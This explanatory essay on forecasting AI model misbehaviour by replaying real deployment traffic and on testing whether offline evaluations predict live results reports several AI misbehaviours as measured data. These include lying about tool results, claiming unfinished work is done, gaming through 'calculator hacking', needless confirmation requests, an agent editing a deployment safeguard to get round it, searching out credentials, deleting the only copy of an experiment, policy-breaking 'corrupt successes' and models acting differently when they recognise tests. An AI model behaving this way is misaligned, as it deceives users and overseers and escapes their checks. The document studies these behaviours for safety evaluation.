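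Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). This gap somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt and the set therefore gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change this much, so the results for all changes also matter. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

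Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast will reproduce that ordering. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the GPT-5.2 rates. A more useful measure is the median error, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

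The five categories below, all from GPT-5.4, show how uneven the forecasts were. Rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
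| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most accurate in the first row, where it forecast the tripling of lying about tools almost exactly. It was least accurate in the last row, on *calculator hacking*, which means using the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if the model had run a search. The simulation underestimated this behavior by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three.

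For the formal comparison, the team scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood. If the graders flag K of N live responses and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no support to the hypothesis that it forecasts better overall (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate that average. The loss on fabricated facts, the fourth row of the table, was larger than the whole deficit, while the gain on lying about tools nearly offset it.

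The simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of this difference is expected, because a forecast of no change must do badly where there was a change. The simulation also beat the challenging-prompts baseline in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin.

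The shop can reasonably use last month's failure rate as a first forecast for a new version of the refund agent. The replay is most useful when its failure rate differs from last month's. If replies in the replay misreport what the payment tool returned three times as often as last month, someone should read those replies before the release. The shop should trust a low forecast less, given what happened with calculator hacking.

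There is less evidence for the audit in step 3. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, had the team run it then, but that is only one success, and the behaviour was very common in that model. For GPT-5.4, the audit of live conversations found nothing new. The team concludes that no new misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, assuming the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times in the sample. Like a test suite, a replay will usually miss rarer failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

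### Mismatched environments and shifted requests

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the live one, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will meet. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in live use. Then

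r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the full forecast error. On the right, the first factor is the *prefix shift*, since only the source of the conversations differs, and the second is the *environment mismatch*, since only the setting differs. The factors can partly cancel. For example, if the mismatch halves the rate and the shift raises it by half, the forecast is only 25% too low.

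Environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the sampling pipeline and the live one, and has since fixed it.

The shop has a mismatch if the search index in its test environment still returns the 30-day policy, because the candidate will refuse refunds that it would grant in live use. The shop can find this fault by replaying the *current* version on its own requests and checking that the failure rate matches the live one. Prefix shift is harder to remove. When the shop extended its refund window from 30 days to 45, customers with five-week-old kettles began to write in, and last month's log contains few of them. Recent traffic should help, because Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied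 more within one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt complicate that comparison, however.

OpenAI now reduces the effect of mismatch by comparing one simulation with another. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, the forecast is the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 when both continue the same kind of conversation in the same environment, so a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. The shop should likewise replay both versions of its agent, even though it already has live results for the current one.

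The same report shows how easily the fifth step can fail. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation pipeline too much after making them. To learn whether its replays can be trusted, a team has to keep the old pipeline and graders running until it has the live results.

### Grading only the last turn

The candidate model writes one turn, and the graders label only that turn. Everything before it came from an older model. Suppose the kettle customer writes back the next day to ask where her money is. In the replay, the candidate reads the case note that the current version left. If the candidate's own notes tend to omit the payment method, the replay won't reveal this, because the candidate never works from its own notes.

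In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That may hold for chat but not for agents that store information between turns. The rates are also per turn, not per conversation. If 200 turns in 100,000 contain a false claim and turns fail independently, about 1% of five-turn conversations will contain at least one.

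### When tools depend on outside state

Even in one turn, an agent may call tools hundreds of times before it replies. Those tools read and change state outside the conversation, and that state has changed since the original run.

Suppose the shop replays the kettle request ten days later and lets the candidate use the live tools. The eligibility check now counts 48 days since delivery and rejects the refund, or it finds that the current version already paid it. If the checks pass anyway, the candidate sends a real customer another $48. A replay with live tools can therefore produce wrong scores and cause the harm that the team was trying to forecast.

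Recorded tool results remove the danger. When the candidate calls the eligibility check with the same arguments as the current version did, the software returns the stored result (eligible, $48, gift card). This works only until the candidate does something different. If it first asks the carrier whether the parcel was damaged in transit, the log has no result to return. If it offers the customer a $20 partial refund, the stored confirmation of a $48 payment is wrong, and so is every later lookup of that payment. After the first changed action, the recorded steps no longer match the run. Developers have the same problem when they rerun a failed run with one step changed to look for its cause.

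Williams and colleagues had another language model write the missing tool results. They took about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's own employees, choosing at random among runs for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and a separate GPT-5.4 acted as the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could repeat the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one
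- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where it could execute commands
- a searchable store of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

In a test of realism, a GPT-5.4 judge saw the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated turn half the time. It did so in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic gave misalignment rates close to the real ones, just about within the error bars.

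The 49.5% shows that this particular judge could not tell simulated runs from real ones. In the GPT-5.6 report, the simulated run passed as real in 42% of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. A more capable judge may well detect more differences, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the candidate model had also changed.

Realistic simulated results can still be wrong. "Eligible, $48, gift card" and "not eligible" are equally plausible answers from the shop's eligibility tool, but only one is correct for a given order on a given day. The original run is the simulator's best source of information, but it helps least when the candidate takes a different path, which is when a team most needs to know what would have happened.

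A shop has an easier job than OpenAI because most of its tools are ordinary software over its own database. It can restore a copy of the database from just before the request, set the clock to day 38 and run the real eligibility code. The candidate's refund then changes the copy, so later lookups reflect it. The shop needs a language model only to simulate services it can't copy, such as the carrier's tracking page.

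OpenAI has since used simulated tools to assess newer models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. In one flagged run, a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the script to make an exception and tried to deploy. With real tools, the deployment could have reached a live system. Flags for searching out credentials rose from Sol to Astra even though the total fell, so a team should look at each kind of failure separately.

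There is a little evidence that such forecasts are accurate for agents. The simulation indicated more severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model.

### Whether the model can tell

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Real conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do.

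Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read complete runs and judged whether each came from live use or from a test. It labeled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It also labeled at least 98.9% of runs as tests in every group of conventional evaluations, which included programming tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. Its reasoning suggested that it often recognized tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

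The detector measures whether a model can tell, when asked, that it is being tested. A second monitor looked for spontaneous reasoning by the model that someone was testing its alignment. It found this in 0.018% of live conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests. A third monitor looked for any reasoning about oversight or grading. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

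Results for newer models working as agents are less reassuring. In the Codex replay, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that this comparison is imperfect because several models produced the original traffic, and it reports nearly identical rates of reasoning about oversight in live and simulated use. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, but this check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't voice. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

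Some of this awareness has nothing to do with the replay. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, trigger this awareness in both real and simulated use. This gives the shop another reason to restore the database properly, because an order that shows a refund before the agent has paid one is such a surprise.

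### Private logs and a public substitute

Replay needs real conversations, which contain personal information. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it first ran software to remove account identifiers and identifying details. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, developer traffic and any conversation with a file attached, so its forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

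Similar filters could distort a replay at the shop. Customers with broken goods often attach photos, so dropping every message with an attachment would remove many of the damage claims. Removing personal details can also break a case. If software blanks out "4417", the candidate can't look up the order. If the candidate then mentions the number that the lookup would have returned, a judge reading the blanked record may think the candidate made it up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's own removal of identifying details may have caused facts to be wrongly flagged as fabricated, and may have affected two models unequally. The shop should replace each order number with a made-up one and use that number in the request, the case note and the copied database.

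Outside auditors have no private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Three GPT-5-series models each continued 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

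Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in live traffic, although the models in the original conversations predate the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the graders without the model's private reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled.

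The public data worked worst for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, given the average of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories. The weakness is still unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. To replay refund requests, an auditor would need public records of agents using tools, and someone with access to private logs would have to check that forecasts from those records match live rates.

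## Whether offline scores predict live results

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a model will misbehave, but teams usually use a test suite to find out whether a version that scores higher will also do better with customers. A suite has *predictive validity* when higher offline scores for unreleased versions correlate with better live results after release.

### Forecasts and after-the-fact correlations

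Suppose the shop has released eight versions of its refund agent, and the versions with higher suite scores tended to give a larger share of customers the right refund. This correlation, computed after the fact, can overstate how well the suite predicts live results. The team may have tried six scores and kept the one that fitted, or rewritten the suite after seeing which versions did well. To test predictive validity, the team has to freeze the suite, the judge and the rule that turns a score into a forecast, then record the forecast before running the A/B test.

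*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that teams usually validate an offline test by comparing a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on single outputs, or a benchmark's ranking of models with human preferences. A release decision depends instead on whether changes in the offline score go with changes in the live result when the team revises a prompt or swaps a model. Medical researchers met this problem earlier. A blood marker can track survival across patients, yet a drug that improves the marker may not extend anyone's life. In the shop, a judge could agree with reviewers about the politeness of every reply even if politer versions solved no more refund requests. Because the comparison is between changes, each A/B test counts as one data point, even if the team judged 10,000 runs to get the offline score.

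### Eleven versions of a bank's support agent

The best-known claim that offline scores predict live results for a customer-service agent comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers who ask where their new card is. The agent looks up the delivery, checks it against the expected date, asks about the address and, in later versions, sends a replacement.

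The team scored conversations on five criteria with an LLM judge. To calibrate the judge, three operations analysts labelled each conversation pass or fail and explained why, and the team treated the majority verdict as correct. The team then improved the judge's instructions with GEPA, a prompt optimiser. A stronger model reads the judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons and proposes new wording, and GEPA keeps the versions that perform best. The team set aside 30% of the labels to measure the judge's final accuracy.

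| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always guessing the commoner label | Short hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| Completeness of the resolution | 90 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

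The address criterion shows what the optimiser changed. Under the hand-written prompt, which had about 12 lines, the agent failed for not collecting an address even when the customer only wanted to track a parcel. The optimised prompt has about 80 lines, and its first step is to check whether the customer needs a new card.

Gupta and colleagues report margins of less than one point for the optimised prompts, but these accuracies are less certain than that, because the margins cover only the variation between five repeats of the experiment. The test set was 30% of 90 conversations, or 27, so an accuracy of 89% means 24 correct labels. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 96%, which includes the 78% that a judge would get by always giving the more common label. The delivery-data judge has a much larger test set and clearly improved, from 58% to 73%, but its labels still differ from the analysts'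 on more than one conversation in four.

The team also checked whether different models gave the same verdicts, using *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It reports this for the reissue criterion only, across seven models. With the hand-written prompt, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same verdict. With the optimised prompt they reached 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. A team can therefore change the judge model without changing many verdicts. High agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, though, since seven models that follow the same detailed instructions will also share the mistakes in them.

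Nubank then tested versions V0 to V10 of the agent on real customers, starting each new version at 1% of traffic. Customer satisfaction, measured by a survey right after the conversation, rose by 37 points, and the share of customers who needed no human agent rose by 29 points. Both measures matter because an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult customers to human agents.

Gupta and colleagues plotted each version's change in the judges' average failure rate against its change in satisfaction. V8 and V10 cut failures by about 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in satisfaction. V6 barely improved on either measure. The team calls the correlation strong and concludes that offline improvements will carry over to customers, but it provides only the scatterplot and gives no coefficient in the text.

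The plot is good evidence that the agent improved on both measures, but weaker evidence that the score can be used to pick the better of two new versions. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions gained a set procedure, then a tool for tracking deliveries, then the ability to reissue a card. An agent that can't reissue cards will probably do badly on a reissue criterion and will also annoy customers who need a card, so anyone could have predicted without a judge that adding this ability would help.

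One comparison in the study holds more things constant. The team built one variant on GPT-4.1 and another on GPT-5, with a small change to the instructions. The GPT-5 variant had fewer failures on every criterion except conciseness, and it also did better with customers. The offline scores correctly predicted the live result, but this is one comparison, and a random guess would be right half the time.

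The team also used the judges' scores to exclude unpromising variants before or during the tests, so the plot can't show whether the judges wrongly rejected any that customers would have liked.

Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the relation between offline gains and satisfaction doesn't transfer easily. Satisfaction with its debt-management agent rose by 40 points, while judged failures fell by only 3.5 points. For its credit-limit agent, errors in using the customer's account details fell by 15 points and errors in empathy by 11, while satisfaction rose by 4.5. The criteria differ between agents, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but satisfaction predictions based on the card agent's results would still have been badly wrong for both.

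### Twenty candidates for a code editor

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. It covers the part of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that suggests edits as a developer types. The model doesn't choose successive actions towards a goal, so it isn't a full agent, and its results are only indirect evidence about agents. The study is still unusually useful because the teams published correlations for the disappointing benchmarks too.

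The teams built the model in two phases. In Phase 1 it learned to suggest edits near the cursor and further away, and in Phase 2 it also learned to complete the line being typed. Of the 24 candidates that reached an A/B test, 20 completed it and four were stopped early, mostly because they were clearly worse. The teams then compared five offline benchmarks with live measures such as the number of suggestions that developers accepted or dismissed.

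The *Simulation Tests* replay recorded editing sessions and award points when the candidate's suggestion matches one that people rated good, or when a judge rates it good. The *pseudo-online evaluation* uses recorded moments when a developer accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion, or when that model suggested nothing. A judge sees what happened at that moment and decides whether the developer would accept or reject the candidate's edit. The teams designed this evaluation to predict live results better than their other benchmarks do.

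They measured association with *Spearman's rank correlation*. It ranks the n candidates on each measure, takes the difference d between each candidate's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

when there are no ties. The result is 1 if both measures give the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. Most pairings had 8 to 10 candidates per phase.

| Offline score | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
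|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions shown | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-online, rejection rate | Suggestions dismissed | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Pseudo-online, acceptances per rejection | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Accuracy in completing several lines of code | Characters kept after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
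| Number of responses with no edit | Characters kept after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |

None of these associations was statistically significant after the teams corrected for the number of pairs they tested. The teams say they have not shown that any benchmark predicts live results.

With ten candidates, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. With eight candidates, it must reach about 0.74. The 0.84 in the table exceeds both thresholds, but it is one of more than 30 displayed correlations. With that many tests, one or two should be significant by chance even if no benchmark predicts live results.

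A study this small would also miss most real correlations. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten candidates would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 30 candidates, before any correction for multiple tests. The Copilot result therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks are useless.

The Simulation Tests still give reason for caution. Higher-scoring candidates showed more suggestions, and developers dismissed more of them, while acceptances hardly changed in Phase 2. The most likely explanation is that the total score rewards a model for making suggestions. It counts good suggestions in cases where one is welcome, while a separate score covers cases where the model should make none. A refund test suite containing only valid claims would have the same fault.

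The pseudo-online evaluation predicted live results better, since its rejection rate rose with dismissals in both phases. The evidence is still limited, however. For acceptances per rejection, the Phase 2 correlation was −0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to +0.34, which includes zero. The teams had also used the same recorded moments to calibrate the grader used to train the models, so the benchmark is not fully independent of the training.

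A benchmark can also be worth keeping even if it doesn't help rank candidates. The teams use a set of 19 cases, all based on faults found in internal testing, to reject candidates that repeat a known fault. Among the Phase 2 candidates, scores on this set had almost no correlation with live measures, which is unsurprising because the scores barely varied. The shop should expect similarly weak correlations from its regression cases.

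### Why both studies can be right

Quality varied more widely among the versions in Nubank's study than in the Copilot study. Nubank compared an agent with almost no tools to one that could solve most of the customer's problem. The Copilot teams compared each candidate with a product that already worked, and mainly aimed to match it. The number of versions doesn't explain the difference in results, since Nubank plotted eleven and the Copilot correlations mostly use eight to ten. Both studies are too small to settle the question alone.

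A narrow range hides a relation that a wide range reveals. If the correlation is ρ across a wide range of versions, and a second group of versions has scores that vary only u times as much, the correlation within the second group is

uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²),

provided the relation is linear with the same scatter throughout. Suppose suite score and live success correlate at 0.8 among versions whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among similar versions, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same relation gives a correlation of only 0.37. Ten such versions would usually produce nothing significant. One and the same relation could thus give Nubank's plot and Copilot's table.

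A wide range of effects can also create a correlation that doesn't exist among similar changes. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes. Within each group, the offline and live effects are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. One group averages −3 on both measures and the other +3. When the groups are pooled, each measure has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so the squared correlation is 81/100, or 0.81. A team could use the offline score to distinguish the groups, but not to pick the better change within a group. In Nubank's case, the two groups could be versions with and without the tools.

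*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score proposed changes to a short-video app's recommendations, and compared the scores with A/B results. The correlation was 0.742 for the judge's correctness score and 0.668 for its overall score. The scores also covered a wide range. Proposals that improved the main live measure had an average correctness score of 7.33, against 3.33 for those that made it worse. This correlation was also calculated after the fact, and the judge scored written strategies rather than versions of an agent, so it is weak evidence on whether a suite can rank two refund agents.

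Prediction also depends on how closely the offline score matches the live measure. Nubank's judges checked whether the agent looked up the delivery and resolved the card problem, which is what the customer had asked for. Most of the Copilot benchmarks measure whether the code is correct, but a developer may dismiss correct code because it appears at a bad moment. One Copilot experiment changed only the editor, so that it no longer showed an ignored suggestion again in a different form. Dismissals fell by 22%, although the model, and therefore its benchmark scores, stayed the same.

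Schultzberg gives a clearer case of mismatch, using 183 A/B tests of headlines on the website Upworthy. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live measure was clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the squared correlation between the true effects on clarity and on clicks was about 0.02, so differences in clarity barely predicted differences in clicks.

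Noise weakens the observed relation further. Both the change in the suite score and the change in the A/B test contain sampling error, and the squared correlation that a team sees is roughly

(reliability of the offline changes) × (reliability of the live changes) × (true squared correlation),

where reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between versions. In Schultzberg's invented support agent, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and the true squared correlation is 0.6, so the team would see 0.24. The Copilot measurements were noisy too. The change in dismissals for the version that Microsoft released was −10%, with a margin of ±10 points. The published correlations don't correct for this, so the true ones may well be stronger. A team can correct its own figures by subtracting the known sampling variances before it computes the correlation, though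 with few versions the corrected figure is itself very uncertain.

### A test with frozen forecasts

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, comes closest to a real predictive test. It aimed to forecast how a conversational assistant that uses tools would affect engagement, meaning how much people use it, over seven days.

The offline score starts with a classifier trained on past conversations to predict whether a user will come back within six hours. Each candidate version answers the same 4,832 cases, and the classifier scores the answers. A formula then produces a forecast from the difference in scores between the candidate and the current version, along with a few facts known in advance, including whether the candidate's underlying model is in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one. The team froze the formula before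 applying it to later A/B tests.

The main test covers 113 comparisons from eight experiments. The forecast made a call, up or down, in 75 of them. The A/B tests found a significant change in 68, and 58 calls matched one in direction. Li and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score, which combines the share of calls that were right (58/75) and the share of real changes that the forecast caught (58/68):

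F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

The forecast never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. Using the classifier's score alone produced 31 such errors and an F1 of 34.3%.

| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, frozen formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Different model tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Same model tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

The last two rows matter most to a team like the shop's. Nearly all of the formula's advantage comes from comparisons between different tiers, where the classifier usually predicted the wrong direction and the tier information corrected it. A team doesn't need a test suite to know which model is more capable. When both versions used the same tier, the formula's lead over the classifier was small enough to be due to chance, and 17 of its 42 predictions concerned changes that the A/B tests could not confirm.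 Testing a revised prompt for the refund agent is a same-tier comparison, as are most of the choices for which Meta uses the forecast.

With an F1 of 67% and no predictions in the wrong direction, the calibrated score is still useful for choosing which versions to test first. Meta already had five other offline evaluators, a mix of judges and rule-based checks, which people consulted when deciding what to test. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the calibrated score reached 72.4%, while the best of the five reached 46.7% and the worst 0%.

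The study also shows that a correlation calculated after the fact can make a formula look more predictive than it is. Forecasts and results correlated at 0.961 on earlier experiments, some of which the team had used to develop the formula. Despite that high correlation, the formula can barely improve on a raw classifier for versions of the same tier.

The main test has limits too. The forecasts were made before the results were known, but Li and colleagues chose how to analyse them, including the split by tier, afterwards. Many of the 113 comparisons share a control group, so they provide less information than 113 separate experiments would. Engagement is also a poor goal for many agents, as the team acknowledges. Someone who returns within six hours because the first answer was wrong counts as a success, though for the shop, a customer writing again about the same kettle is usually a sign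 of failure.

Li and colleagues also studied which offline cases best predict live results. They had an LLM pick the turns at which a strong and a weak assistant would probably differ, then let a simulated user continue the conversation. With 250 such cases continued for three turns, the F1 was 79.8%, compared with 77.6% for 5,000 cases scored on one reply each, under a slightly more lenient way of counting. However, they chose the settings on the same data, and on a broader set the gain from continuing the conversation was too uncertain to rely on. This is still worth trying for a small team, since 250 well-chosen cases cost much less to score than 5,000.

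### How strong the relation must be

Even a strong relation leaves many releases in doubt. Schultzberg works out when a team could release a version on its offline score alone, without an A/B test. Suppose that, across past changes of the same kind, the true change in suite score has mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, the true change in the live result has mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ, and the two correlate at ρ. The measured change in suite score, x, has a standard error e. If everything follows a normal distribution, the expected live change is

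m = μₗ + b(x − μₛ), where b = ρσₛσₗ / (σₛ² + e²),

its variance is

v = σₗ² − bρσₛσₗ,

and the chance that the live result will not improve is Φ(−m/√v), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

In Schultzberg's example, suite scores change by 0.5 points on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the share of solved tickets changes by 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of a measured suite change is 1 point, and the correlation between the two changes is 0.77, which is higher than a team should expect. A version that gains 2 points on the suite has a 19% chance of failing to raise the share of solved tickets. It must gain 2.94 points to lower that chance to 10%. Only 14% of changes gain that much, and another 6% score badly enough to reject outright, so the team still needs an A/B test for the other 80%. If the correlation is 0.55, the team needs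 an A/B test for 97% of changes.

Those figures assume that the team knows the relation exactly, but it must estimate the relation from past releases, and the shop has eight. In Schultzberg's simulations, each team used 100 past A/B tests to set a rule for releasing on the score alone, aiming for at most 5% of those releases to be bad. One team in five ended up with a rule that exceeded the limit. Developers can make this worse by revising a version until it just passes the threshold, because the versions that barely pass are the riskiest.

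If a judge's accuracy differs between versions, offline scores can even predict a change in the wrong direction, and adding test cases makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the judge correctly accepts 90% of the current version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, and a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

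The most practical course for a small team is to record, before each A/B test, whether the suite forecasts a better or a worse live result, and afterwards what happened. Coin flips would get at least eight out of ten forecasts right about 5.5% of the time and at least nine about 1%, so nine correct forecasts would be fair evidence that the suite can predict the direction of live results. The team should also compare its record with the rule "every new version is better". If eight of the ten versions did improve on the last one, that rule gets eight right without any offline tests.

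If the shop trusts the suite enough to release some versions without an A/B test, the record will have no live results for those versions. Large gains on the suite could stop helping customers, and A/B tests on only the doubtful versions would not reveal it. Schultzberg's remedy is to A/B test a random share of the versions that the team would otherwise have released on their scores alone.

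## Why a correct final result is not enough

Suppose the shop runs its agent on 1,000 refund requests in a test copy of its database, and 900 runs end correctly, for an outcome score of 90%. In 45 of those 900 runs, the agent paid the refund without calling the eligibility check. Those customers happened to qualify, so the payments and replies were still correct. If a run must have both a correct result and a completed check to count as sound, only 855 of the 1,000 runs qualify, or 85.5%.

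The missing 4.5 points matter more than they seem to. Suppose the agent skipped the check in 50 of 1,000 runs, and nine in ten customers were eligible. Then 45 of those runs ended correctly, and in the other five the agent refunded an ineligible customer. The outcome score reflects only those five, along with 95 other failures, while a step score for the check counts all 50. If a sale later brings in more late claims, so that only six in ten customers are eligible, the same fault will cause 20 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests instead of five.

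This is one of four independent arguments for scoring intermediate artifacts. The others concern repairs, stored errors and early warnings.

### Forbidden and lucky routes

The argument from the skipped check has three premises. First, some routes to a correct result break a rule or work only by luck. Second, evaluators can't always distinguish these routes from sound ones by looking only at the final result. Third, the route matters, either because breaking the rule is itself a harm or because the same route will fail on other requests.

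The second premise doesn't hold for every bad route. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but a more thorough check of the final result would have found that the directory was missing. No inspection of the final result can reveal a skipped eligibility check when the customer qualifies, because the result is the same either way.

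Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents succeed improperly. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge every run on six criteria. Four concerned integrity: whether the agent's actions followed policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether it reported data accurately. The other two were whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered their questions. They call a successful run that fails any of the six criteria a *corrupt success*.

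| Model | Retail, task success | Retail, success with all six met | Airline, task success | Airline, success with all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on task success but lower when all six criteria are counted.

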